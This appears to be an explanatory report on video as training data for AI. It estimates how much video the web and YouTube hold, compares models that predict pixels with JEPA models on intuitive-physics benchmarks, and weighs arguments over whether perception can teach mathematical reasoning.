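BabyView's 868 hours took years to gather, but people upload that much video to YouTube in under two minutes. A developer who wants to train on video at scale will therefore look to the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much video the web held as of 2024 and expressed it in text tokens, so that it could be compared with their figures for text.

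| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web, the pages that search engines list | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms such as Facebook | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

By these figures, all the world's images and video amount to about half as much data as the text on the whole web. This is surprising, because one film takes up more disk space than a thousand novels.

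### Converting pictures to tokens

The result depends on how much text a picture is worth. Earlier research had found that an image carries at least as much information as about three tokens of text. Image-processing software often turns a picture into hundreds of tokens, though these probably overlap a good deal. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean of 3 and 300, √(3 × 300) = 30, to get about 30 tokens, or 24 words, per picture. A trillion pictures a year for ten years then gives the 300 trillion tokens in the table. This counts all pictures taken, many of which never leave somebody's phone.

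For video, the paper counts each second as one picture. YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about a trillion seconds a year, and the paper assumes ten years at that rate. It then divides by YouTube's 7 percent share of internet traffic to estimate all the video on the web. The arithmetic contains an error. At 30 tokens per second, YouTube alone would come to about 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion the paper gives, and all video would come to about 4,000 trillion, more than the text on the whole web. The table's figure of 1,350 trillion fits a rate of ten tokens per second.

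Even at 30 tokens, a second of video counts as only 120 bytes of text. On a DVD, which holds about two hours of video in 4.7 gigabytes, a second takes up 650,000 bytes. At DVD quality, YouTube would fill more than five exabytes (five million terabytes), while the text of the indexed web would fill about two petabytes (2,000 terabytes). Converting video to tokens this way removes nearly all of this difference, on the assumption that a model can't use most of the data in the file.

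*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a later estimate from Epoch AI, where Villalobos works, uses 22 tokens per image or second of video. This figure is based on an efficient encoder that can describe an image in 32 tokens drawn from a smaller vocabulary than a language model's. About ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video then add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Video accounts for about half of that, which is a sixth of the earlier figure.

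Most of the drop comes from interpreting the same 7 percent differently. Villalobos and colleagues took it to mean that the rest of the internet holds 13 times as much video as YouTube. Epoch AI took it to suggest that the whole internet probably holds not much more video than YouTube alone. Neither inference is safe, because traffic depends on what people watch rather than how much video is stored.

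TikTok provides a rough check on Epoch AI's total for video. Educating Silicon, a blog that has tried to add up all the text in the world, used the company's transparency reports to estimate that users had posted about 250 billion videos by 2024, at 35 to 40 seconds each. That makes about nine trillion seconds, roughly as much as YouTube. Unless TikTok has since removed a large share of these videos, Epoch AI's total is too low by a factor of about two.

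### Counting YouTube by guessing

For most of its history YouTube did not say how many videos it held, so researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the number by guessing video addresses at random. Each address ends in an 11-character code representing a number between zero and 2⁶⁴, or about 18.4 quintillion, and YouTube appears to assign these numbers at random. Multiplying the share of guesses that hit a video by 18.4 quintillion estimates the total number of videos. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, compares the method to dialing random telephone numbers. If an area code has ten million possible numbers and one call in a hundred connects, about 100,000 people there have a phone.

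On YouTube, only about one in 1.5 billion guessed video codes matches a real video. The researchers sped up the guessing by using the site's search engine, which ignores capitalization, so one search could test about 32,000 codes at once. About one search in 50,000 found a video. Even so, their computing cluster needed months to find about 10,000 videos. With a sample that size, random error in the estimated total is only about 1 percent. The team then used the sample to check a faster method, which searches only for codes that contain a hyphen. That method takes a few hours, according to Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) in *TubeStats and TokStats*.

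*The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) estimates that YouTube had about 15 billion public videos in mid-2024, averaging 558 seconds each, or 2.3 billion hours in total. In April 2025 YouTube announced that it had passed 20 billion uploads, and when the researchers reran their scripts the next day, they got 19.4 billion. The two numbers agree well, especially since random guessing finds only public videos.

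That is the latest count from random sampling. The research firm Omdia has a newer figure of 29 billion at the end of December 2025, reported in Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). Growth from 20 billion to 29 billion in eight months would require about 36 million uploads a day, while YouTube's own figure in April was "over 20 million". Omdia's count may include videos that the sampling misses, or uploads may have sped up a lot.

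The total running time, which matters more for training a model than the number of videos, has changed much less. Omdia puts it at 280,000 years, or about 2.5 billion hours, only 6 percent more than the sampled figure for mid-2024. This is probably because Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips, make up over 90 percent of new uploads.

### From hours to tokens

If a developer samples one frame per second and turns each frame into 256 tokens, the number Tong and colleagues used, an hour of video comes to 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens. A billion hours comes to about 920 trillion. The table applies this and other conversions to YouTube's 2.3 billion hours.

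| Conversion | Tokens per hour | YouTube, in trillions of tokens | Compared with the indexed web's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens per second (Epoch AI's low end) | 7,200 | 17 | One-thirtieth |
| 22 tokens per second (Epoch AI's central guess) | 79,000 | 180 | One-third |
| 256 tokens every ten seconds | 92,000 | 210 | Two-fifths |
| 256 tokens every second | 920,000 | 2,100 | 4 times |
| 1,024 tokens every second | 3.7 million | 8,500 | 17 times |
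| 256 tokens for each of 24 frames a second | 22 million | 51,000 | 100 times |

The last total is about 3,000 times the first for the same videos. All of these conversions are plausible. Epoch AI notes that Chameleon-34B, a multimodal model, used 1,024 tokens per image. A robot may need many frames a second to see a cup start to tip, but one frame every ten seconds would be more than enough for a lecture filmed from the back of a hall.

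The volume claim is therefore clearly true in bytes but undecided in tokens. A better conversion rate between video and text would have to come from training models and measuring how much text produces the same improvement as an hour of video. The rate would vary by task. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, 520 billion tokens of video were almost no help in predicting text, but they might help a great deal in predicting where a ball will land.

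### Instrument archives

Scientific instruments have filled archives of a similar size. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had produced an exabyte of stored data by 2025, on some 60,000 tapes (Harris, *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC*). The whole tape archive at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, also includes other physics data. It held more than 1.4 exabytes in June 2026 and took in 62 petabytes in October 2025 alone (Leduc, 2026, *CERN CTA Service*). CERN expects an upgraded collider to start in 2030 and generate ten times as much data.

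Other fields are catching up. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the southern sky every few nights, produces about 20 terabytes of images a night. Its ten-year survey should yield some 60 petabytes of raw images, about as much as CERN wrote to tape in that October. NASA's archive of Earth observations, much of it from satellites, holds more than 100 petabytes, and the public archives of DNA reads hold tens of petabytes.

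These archives contain only the data that people chose to keep. CERN's Large Hadron Collider smashes billions of protons together every second, and its detectors can't read out every collision. A filter called a trigger keeps the tiny fraction that look interesting to physicists and discards the rest. Even after filtering, CERN's data center processed about a petabyte a day during the collider's second run, from 2015 to 2018. A model trained on the archive could not discover a pattern that appears only in the discarded collisions.

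Ordinary cameras lose far more data because nobody saves it. Manufacturers made about seven billion camera sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, about a thousand times the stock on the web. The supply of perceptual data is therefore limited more by what people choose to record and store than by what cameras can capture.

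Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that astronomy and genomics produce several exabytes of compressed data a year, and convert it to roughly 10¹⁸ tokens, a thousand times their stock of text, images and video. Most of that difference comes from a change of method. They divided the bytes of scientific data by about four, the number of bytes in a token of text, but converted video using a guess at its useful content. Dividing YouTube's five exabytes by four would also have given more than 10¹⁸ tokens.

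### What to subtract

The size of a DNA archive overstates how much distinct data it holds, because genomes are so similar. People differ in at most 0.4 percent of the genome, according to Epoch AI, so after the first person's three billion letters, a second person's genome adds no more than about 12 million new ones. Epoch AI expects the world's genetic and protein sequences to come to tens of trillions of tokens once duplicates are removed, which is less than the text on the web. Telescope images are also repetitive. The Rubin Observatory will photograph each patch of sky about 800 times, and most of the stars will look the same every time. Astronomers want the repeats because they reveal whatever has moved or exploded, but the 800th picture of an unchanged star adds as much to a byte count as the first.

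Not all text is usable either, so a fair comparison has to discount text as well as other data. FineWeb, a widely used collection of English web text, has 15 trillion tokens, but Educating Silicon notes that removing all duplicates would leave only three or four trillion. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without hurting a model's performance. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for video.

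The random samples show that much of YouTube isn't footage of the physical world. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023) reports that nearly 30 percent of the videos researchers watched and sorted by hand were about video games. A model trained on game footage learns the physics that the game's programmers wrote. Of the sampled videos with sound, about 41 percent were entirely or almost entirely music. Some videos contain little motion. Zuckerman and McGrady found selfies set to music, and suspect that phone apps that turn photos into videos help explain why 4 percent of YouTube videos have never been viewed.

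Video overlaps with text mainly through speech. About 54 percent of the sampled videos with sound had someone talking in the first minute. Educating Silicon assumed that a quarter of all YouTube videos contain useful speech and estimated that transcribing them would yield seven trillion tokens, about half the size of FineWeb. Developers can collect those words without training on the video frames, and some already have. Zuckerman and McGrady cite reporting that OpenAI built Whisper, its transcription model, to turn YouTube videos into training text. If the useful part of a video is mostly what people say in it, as Villalobos and colleagues think possible, then a second of video is worth at most four or five tokens, and YouTube adds little to the stock of text.

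### Whose data is it?

A large stock of data is of little use to developers who can't access it. Google owns YouTube, and an Omdia analyst told Cyprus Mail that the site provides the core of the video training data for Gemini. Other companies have to scrape YouTube or license videos from the people who made them. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, partly, they believe, because companies scrape it for AI training. The blocks also interrupt the researchers' own sampling, so outsiders are losing the ability to count the videos as well as collect them.

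Copyright limits the quality of available data more than the quantity. Epoch AI argues that legal disputes probably won't shrink the supply of text much. Individual authors can seldom prove that a company used their work or afford to sue, and large publishers can sell licenses. But large publishers also tend to own the best-made material. The same presumably holds for video. According to Omdia, professionally filmed content takes up 46 percent of viewing time on YouTube and music videos 33 percent, and film studios and record labels can afford to sue.

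Consent is a bigger problem for YouTube's rarely watched videos. The median video has 41 views. The samples that Zuckerman and McGrady watched included family birthdays, homework, condo board meetings and messages to friends, and they note that the uploaders may not realize strangers can find these videos. They share their lists only with researchers who sign a privacy agreement. This complicates the novelty claim, because unedited scenes from ordinary homes are where one would look for things that nobody has written down, and the people in them are the least likely to have expected an audience, especially an AI company.

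Private text raises the same problem on a larger scale. Educating Silicon estimates that stored emails and instant messages contain about 1,850 trillion tokens, several times the text on the indexed web. If a company felt free to use all kinds of private data, it would gain a huge amount of text as well as video.

### What one developer can use

Google already has more video than it could easily train on. LeCun assumes that a current language model is trained on 30 trillion tokens. At 256 tokens per second, about 33 million hours of video would supply that many, which is just over 1 percent of YouTube. More uploads would therefore make little difference to Google, which would gain more from knowing which 1 percent to train on.

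A developer without a video platform has much less video to work with. The 520 billion video tokens that Tong and colleagues used would come to about 560,000 hours at the same rate, or 0.025 percent of YouTube. Recordings that pair video with a robot's actions are scarcer still. Such a developer may not need more video yet, though. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI expects public human text to be enough until at least 2027, and thinks a later shortage could be overcome because models can generate their own training data.

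Many scientific archives are free to use, but reading one in full can take years. CERN keeps its data on tape because tape is cheap and durable, but a robot has to fetch each cartridge before a drive can read it. In February 2025, the busiest month for reading that Leduc shows, the system read 28.8 petabytes. At that rate, reading all 1.4 exabytes once would take about four years, and physicists couldn't use the system for their own reading during that time.

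## Why is video harder to learn from than text?

Video is harder for a model to learn from than text, even when a developer has plenty of it. A language model can score every possible next token because its vocabulary holds only perhaps 100,000 of them. No model can score every possible next video frame one by one, because even a color frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible frames has more than 360,000 digits.

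### The average of two futures

Suppose a white ball rolls across a dark table, hits a peg and goes left or right with equal probability. A language model completing "the ball went" can assign 50 percent probability to each of "left" and "right" without ever having to output a word halfway between them.

The simplest way to train a video model is to minimize the average squared difference between each predicted pixel and the real one. Suppose a white ball (brightness 1) on a black background (brightness 0) is equally likely to go left or right. A model that always draws the ball on the left is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is off by 1 both where it drew the ball and where the ball really is, so its squared error at those pixels averages 0.5 over the two outcomes. A model that draws a gray ball of brightness 0.5 in both places has a squared error of 0.25 there every time.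 Training therefore favors the picture with two gray balls, even though it is wrong whichever way the ball goes.

Real scenes have far more than two possible outcomes, and averaging them produces a blur. In a Paris talk reported by The Next Web, LeCun gave the example of a camera panning across a room. The model can't know what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

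Switching from squared to absolute error doesn't solve the problem. If the ball has three equally likely exits, the best prediction is then an empty table, because each exit is empty two times in three. Giving each position its own probability fails too. With two equally likely exits, independent draws would produce two balls a quarter of the time and no ball another quarter. The model has to choose the details of a frame together. The Zero-shot World Model trained on BabyView avoided much of this difficulty because it received a tenth of the second frame, which often shows which way things moved.

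### Generating one future by removing noise

Generative video models produce one possible future in full detail instead of an average. Most do so by removing noise. During training, the program mixes a real video with random noise. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, write the mixture as

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

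where x₀ is the clean video and ε is the noise. As t increases, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows until almost only noise is left. The network learns to estimate the clean video from the mixture.

To generate a video, the program starts with pure noise. The network's first estimate is a blur, because the noise is consistent with nearly any video, and the program moves only a small step toward it. In the peg example, the noise may be slightly brighter on the left. That makes a ball on the left slightly more likely, so the next estimate shows the ball more strongly on the left, and the next step reinforces this. After many steps, the video shows one sharp ball. With different starting noise, the ball may go right. Some generators, such as Google's VideoPoet, instead predict visual tokens in order, much as a language model does, so each choice constrains the later ones.

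The drawback of a video generator is that it has to produce every detail, including those that don't matter. MAGI-1, one of the generators Yuan and colleagues used, took about four and a half minutes on eight high-end graphics chips to make one short clip.

### Predicting a description instead of a picture

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design LeCun favors, predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a video and never draws it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, present Meta's best-known version. Its training repeats four steps:

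1. The program cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers, called a representation.
3. A predictor receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs a list for each hidden block.
4. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor so that the predictions come closer to the target encoder's lists.

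The model learns its own descriptions of video, so it can leave out unpredictable details. Assran and colleagues contrast the path of a moving object, which is worth representing, with the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

This freedom also allows a trivial solution. If both encoders described every scene with the same list, say all zeros, every prediction would be perfect and the model would have learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 takes two precautions. The program never adjusts the target encoder to reduce the error, a rule called stop-gradient. Instead, the target encoder slowly follows the first one. After each training step, its parameters become

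θ_target ← α θ_target + (1 − α) θ

where θ stands for the first encoder's parameters and α is close to 1. The first encoder therefore has to match descriptions that still differ from scene to scene, and can't simply pull both sides toward zero. This works in practice, but the formula doesn't rule out the trivial solution, which would still have an error of zero. Researchers are looking for more principled methods, and the subtitle of *LeVJEPA* (2026) promises video pretraining "without the heuristics".

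The moving target also makes progress harder to measure. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of surgical video, points out that a JEPA's error can fall just because its descriptions have changed, whereas a language model's error on a fixed text can be compared throughout training. Researchers therefore freeze the encoder and test how well a small added classifier, called a probe, can use its output.

A JEPA doesn't fully escape the averaging problem either. *VJEPA* (2026), from a separate project despite its name, notes that V-JEPA still makes a single prediction. If V-JEPA's description of the table includes the ball's side, the best single prediction may lie between left and right. If the description omits the side, the model has discarded the most important fact in the scene. *VJEPA* proposes predicting a spread of possible descriptions instead.

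Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, about 0.04 percent of YouTube. With a probe, it correctly identified 77 percent of the actions in a set of short clips of hand movements. It was also 44 percent better than the previous best model at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next. Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million clips raised average accuracy on six tests by only one point. Filtering a large YouTube collection to resemble well-chosen datasets raised it by 1.4 points over the unfiltered version. A 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, also trains on predictions for the visible blocks, so it describes each part of the picture in more detail, according to *Human-JEPA* (2026).

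### Surprise at impossible events

Infants tend to look longer at events that break the rules they have learned, and researchers have adapted this test for video models. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested the original V-JEPA on pairs of videos that differed in one event. In one pair, a ball rolled behind a screen and either came out or vanished. The model predicted a representation of the upcoming frames, and its prediction error was the measure of surprise. It passed if the error was larger for the impossible video.

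V-JEPA judged 98 percent of pairs correctly on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 percent on a second benchmark and 62 percent on a third. Guessing would score 50 percent on each. A pixel-predicting model and two multimodal language models barely beat untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video still scored above 70 percent on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues argue from these results that a system can learn intuitive physics without inborn knowledge of objects. But V-JEPA was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other, and it could process only three or four seconds of video at a time.

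*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. The table gives the percentage correct on both versions.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Descriptions | 98 | 55 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Descriptions | 87 | 56 |
| Cosmos | Compressed video that it can turn back into pixels | 85 | 49 |
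| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56 | 56 |
| People | | | 92 |

Cosmos, a generative model, nearly matched V-JEPA 2 on the older test, so the 2025 results don't show that only a JEPA can learn these rules. On the newer test, all the models scored close to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about today's multimodal models.

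V-JEPA 2 still had this weakness in late 2026. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling, so stopping was normal over the platform and impossible over the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so its error followed the ball's motion regardless of whether that motion was possible. A sudden stop may be harder to predict than a continued fall.

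Hristov and colleagues also set a cutoff above which surprise would count as a violation. It flagged 69 percent of the possible videos, including every one in which a ball landed normally on the platform. In a separate test of a smaller V-JEPA 2 with realistic collisions and other interactions, surprise was often higher for a frozen frame than for the original moving clip. But a probe did find a little physics in the large model's descriptions, separating possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 58 percent accuracy, compared with 49 percent for VideoMAEv2.

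A model can also get the right answer from the wrong part of the video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and counted only the error there. With this scoring, a V-JEPA trained on SAYCam fell from about 80 to 54 percent on a test of whether objects move along continuous paths, so most of its apparent success came from other places or times in the video. A much larger V-JEPA rose from 68 to 73 percent on the same test, so the method exposes some successes as false but not all.

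### What generators have learned about physics

Video generators can be tested differently because people can watch their output. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a caption, and generates the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and how closely their pixels match. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, and a score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

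In January 2025 the best of eight models scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10, although its videos looked the most realistic. When continuing a scene in which a burning match goes into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear from nowhere and catch fire. Another model, Lumiere, turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green.

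Scores on the original benchmark have since risen, but unevenly:

| Generator | From one frame | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, January 2025 | 10 | |
| VideoPoet, January 2025 | 20 | 30 |
| MAGI-1 | 30 | 55 |
| MAGI-1 steered by V-JEPA 2 | 36 | 62 |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | 43 | |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 13 | |
| Wan 2.2, spring 2026 | 35 | |

Three seconds of video help so much because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

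Yuan and colleagues steered MAGI-1 by generating 16 candidate videos for each scene, nudging each toward lower V-JEPA 2 surprise during generation, and keeping the least surprising one. A run of the same method won a 2025 contest with a score of 62.6. The method took about 80 times as much computing as generating a single ordinary video. Choosing by VideoMAE's pixel error or a multimodal model's assessment made the score slightly worse. MAGI-1 could evidently already produce better physics than it usually did, and V-JEPA 2 surprise often identified the better attempts.

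This seems to conflict with the falling-ball result. *PhysForce* (2026), which uses V-JEPA's error to train a generator, argues that the error reflects dynamics learned from real video and doesn't merely reward smooth motion. Both findings can hold if surprise catches common faults in generated videos but is unreliable when an event that obeys physics is hard to predict. Yuan and colleagues also found V-JEPA 2 weak on weight and friction. The gain visible to people was modest. When raters had a preference, they judged the steered MAGI-1 videos more physically plausible 55 percent of the time.

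Sora 2's collapse shows how fragile the scores are. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found that 35 percent of its prompts were unclear and 30 percent of its videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. With the original prompts, the April version of Sora 2 often moved the camera, which the scoring penalizes heavily. Better prompts doubled its score to 25. On the corrected benchmark, with better prompts, six generators given a single frame scored between 25 and 35.

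The failures found in 2025 therefore persisted in milder form at least until spring 2026, when Rädsch and colleagues ran these tests. Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark, which penalizes a generator for sending the ball at the peg right if it really went left, even though both outcomes are possible. *LikePhys* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how well a generator removes noise from matched possible and impossible videos. It found that larger models did better but still struggled with complex and chaotic motion.

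### Tasks that nobody trained for

Video generators can also do things that no one trained them to do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then judged the resulting video. They made 18,384 videos across 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. Veo 3 could trace the edges of objects, show which things float, and slide a red dot through a maze.

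Veo 3 found a legal path through five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten tries 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. That is a fast improvement, but counting any success in ten tries overstates the ability of a model that can't identify which of its attempts succeeded. Veo 3 also did worse than guessing at visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating a shape, and it failed to plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

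Some of Veo 3's ability may come from text. The service that runs it uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the rewriter probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture, which makes it harder to credit the maze result to a language model. But Veo 3 itself also learned from captions.

### LeCun's bet against generation

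LeCun thinks that predicting every pixel is a dead end, and that a model should keep only the structure it can predict. His Paris-based company, AMI, is building world models on this principle and has reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round. He expects the earliest uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. He told the Paris audience that AMI's video models already detect impossible events. The falling-ball results concern Meta's V-JEPA 2, not AMI's models, but they are a reason to ask how AMI tested this.

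Others argue that generating video at sufficient scale teaches the same structure. On this view, a model has to predict where juice will go to continue a video of it pouring into water, just as a language model has to learn grammar to continue a sentence. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video generators could become planners and simulators for robotics and science. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to GPT-3, which did many things passably before later models did them well. A skeptic can point to the green pool table as a sign that a generator can do fairly well by reproducing common patterns.

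In practice, the two approaches are more similar than this sounds. Cosmos and many other generators work on compressed video instead of raw pixels. The main remaining difference is that a generator's compressed version must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, while a JEPA's doesn't have to. The best Physics-IQ result came from combining a generator with a JEPA.

Existing comparisons can't settle the dispute because the models differ in size, training data and design as well as in what they predict. On IntPhys, the gap between V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 is larger than the gap between V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same videos with the same computing power, then run the falling-ball test on both, using the generator's noise-removal error as a proxy for surprise.

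Researchers could also vary the irrelevant detail by filming the same rolling balls on a bare table and in windblown grass. If LeCun is right, the generator should need much more video to learn the balls' motion in the grass, while the JEPA should need only a little more. If the generator's disadvantage shrinks steadily as both models grow, the case for scale gets stronger. A test with the peg would favor the generator. A good generator, run a hundred times, should send the ball left about fifty times, whereas V-JEPA 2 cannot express that two futures are possible.

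## Can perception teach abstract and mathematical reasoning?

A video model could learn how every ball rolls and every liquid pours and still know nothing about prime numbers. This possibility is the main objection to the transfer claim. The objection has four premises:

1. Notions such as proof, negation and prime number have no fixed look or sound.
2. A model trained by prediction acquires whatever lowers its error.
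3. Predicting video frames mainly rewards knowledge of texture and motion.
4. Text records the results of people's reasoning, and often the steps.

If all four are true, perceptual data should teach a model about physics and space, but the model would have to learn mathematics from text.

### Fridges, pebbles and a whiteboard

A photograph of a fridge containing only juice, eggs and half a lemon doesn't single out milk as missing, because cheese and many other things are missing too. Someone who opens the fridge expecting milk, however, notices that there is none. Similarly, a video model that predicts a ball will roll out from behind a screen makes a large error if the ball doesn't appear. Prediction can therefore give a model something like "expected but absent". The "not" of logic is much more general, because it applies to any statement, including one that already contains a "not".

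Arranging pebbles can show whether a small number is prime. Twelve pebbles can form a rectangle of three rows of four, while seven can form only a single line. But no arrangement of pebbles shows that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the list must be missing a prime. The proof covers every finite list, including those too long for anyone to lay out.

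When a model predicts video frames, camera noise can add far more to its error than an inability to multiply. Suppose a camera films a teacher writing "7 × 8 =" and then the answer. If the model can't multiply but predicts a two-digit answer, there are 90 possibilities, or about 6.5 bits of uncertainty. In a text version of the sum, those bits are nearly all the error on the answer. In the video, writing the answer might take two seconds, or 48 frames with 150,528 brightness values each. If camera noise adds only a hundredth of a bit per value, the total is about 72,000 bits, roughly 11,000 times as much as the multiplication adds.

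No model can learn to predict the noise, so with enough footage a large enough model could still lower its error by learning to multiply. But it would first learn thousands of regularities about hands, shadows and marker pens that lower its error more. The premise is therefore right about what a video model learns first, but it doesn't show that such a model could never learn arithmetic. Footage in which the next event depends on a correct calculation is also rare outside lessons and games, and the writing on a whiteboard is itself human-authored text.

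LeCun again proposes letting the model ignore the noise. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation with James Manyika of Google, he compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. He imagines a stack of models, each dropping more detail and predicting further ahead than the one below. He had long believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything", but concedes that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text.

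A model that ignores whatever it can't predict could also ignore the answer on the whiteboard, because until it can multiply, "56" is as unpredictable as the flicker. The gas law is also a more favorable example than a proof. Pressure summarizes the behavior of many molecules, so a model could in principle arrive at it by leaving out detail, but it could not get "if A, then not B" from any physical system this way.

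Text records reasoning less completely than the objection assumes. Published proofs leave out failed attempts and skip steps that the author considers obvious.

### Copying minds or compressing the world

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that language models reason because they copy people who can already reason. His essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) first considers another explanation, that the mind may learn by a method similar to next-token prediction. The argument is that next-token prediction is simple and produces mindlike abilities, much as people accept Hooke's law as the right theory of springs because it is simple and predicts well. If the mind did learn this way, the same kind of prediction should have worked about as well on video, and Levine thinks it has not.

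He proposes instead that training on text is "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People spent centuries working out what fractions are and how to add them. A language model can copy the finished concept because its training text uses it millions of times, whereas a video model trained on footage of people cutting cakes would have to derive it from scratch.

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel relayed a Google DeepMind researcher's explanation for why training on images and video does little to improve a model's answers to text questions. In the researcher's view, a model represents images as compressed pixels and text as something closer to meaning. Levine agreed that this was the core of the difficulty. A camera pointed out of the window records clouds, water, cars and people, and a learner could spend decades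 studying the ice particles in the clouds without learning about the people. Most of that detail is already missing from text, but Levine doesn't conclude that text is enough.

Levine's proposed remedy is to give models a purpose when they learn from video. Someone who will have to play tennis after watching a year of assorted sports will learn more if they are told in advance, because they will know what to watch. Levine expects models that control robots to get more out of video for the same reason, though he says this won't solve everything. He argues that interaction data could make perceptual data more useful, mainly for acting in the physical world. Folding laundry for years would give a robot good reason to learn about cloth, but much less reason to learn algebra.

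In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) attributes the lead of language models to the compactness of language. He estimates that the message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a modest video call, takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and how the lock broke, but a learner who only needs to know that the bicycle is gone has to process about 60,000 times as much data. Rothschild argues that this compactness makes general reasoning feasible for a computer, and that only AI systems trained extensively on language can reason well across many subjects.

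Rothschild also says this would be proved wrong if a video model without any language training produced continuations that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's intentions, or if a program learned unfamiliar games as fast as a person does. The chapter makes a narrower claim too, that no network learns intuitive physics from video alone. V-JEPA's success on the first IntPhys test already counts against that claim, but its near-chance scores on the harder version weaken the evidence. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) see video generators as a promising route to general problem-solving. But generators usually learn from captions, so even a clear success would not meet Rothschild's condition that the model have no language training.

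Compact data that no mind produced should teach language models little if they reason because they copy minds, as Levine proposes, but it might teach them a lot if compactness is what matters, as Rothschild proposes. Finzi and colleagues' results slightly favor Rothschild's explanation, because training on patterns from cellular automata, which nobody thought up, helped with other tasks.

AlphaGeometry provides stronger evidence. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from scratch on 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. A separate program first deduces everything it can from the facts given in a problem. If it gets stuck, the model proposes an extra point or line, and the program tries again. Together they solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model's training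 used no human-written proofs or photographs. However, the system still depended on notation and rules of deduction that people had designed, and it could only do geometry.

### What fits on paper

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a PhD candidate at Brown University, argues against both relying on text and simply adding images to it. He holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must include solving physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing the board game Othello, can't be done with pen and paper.

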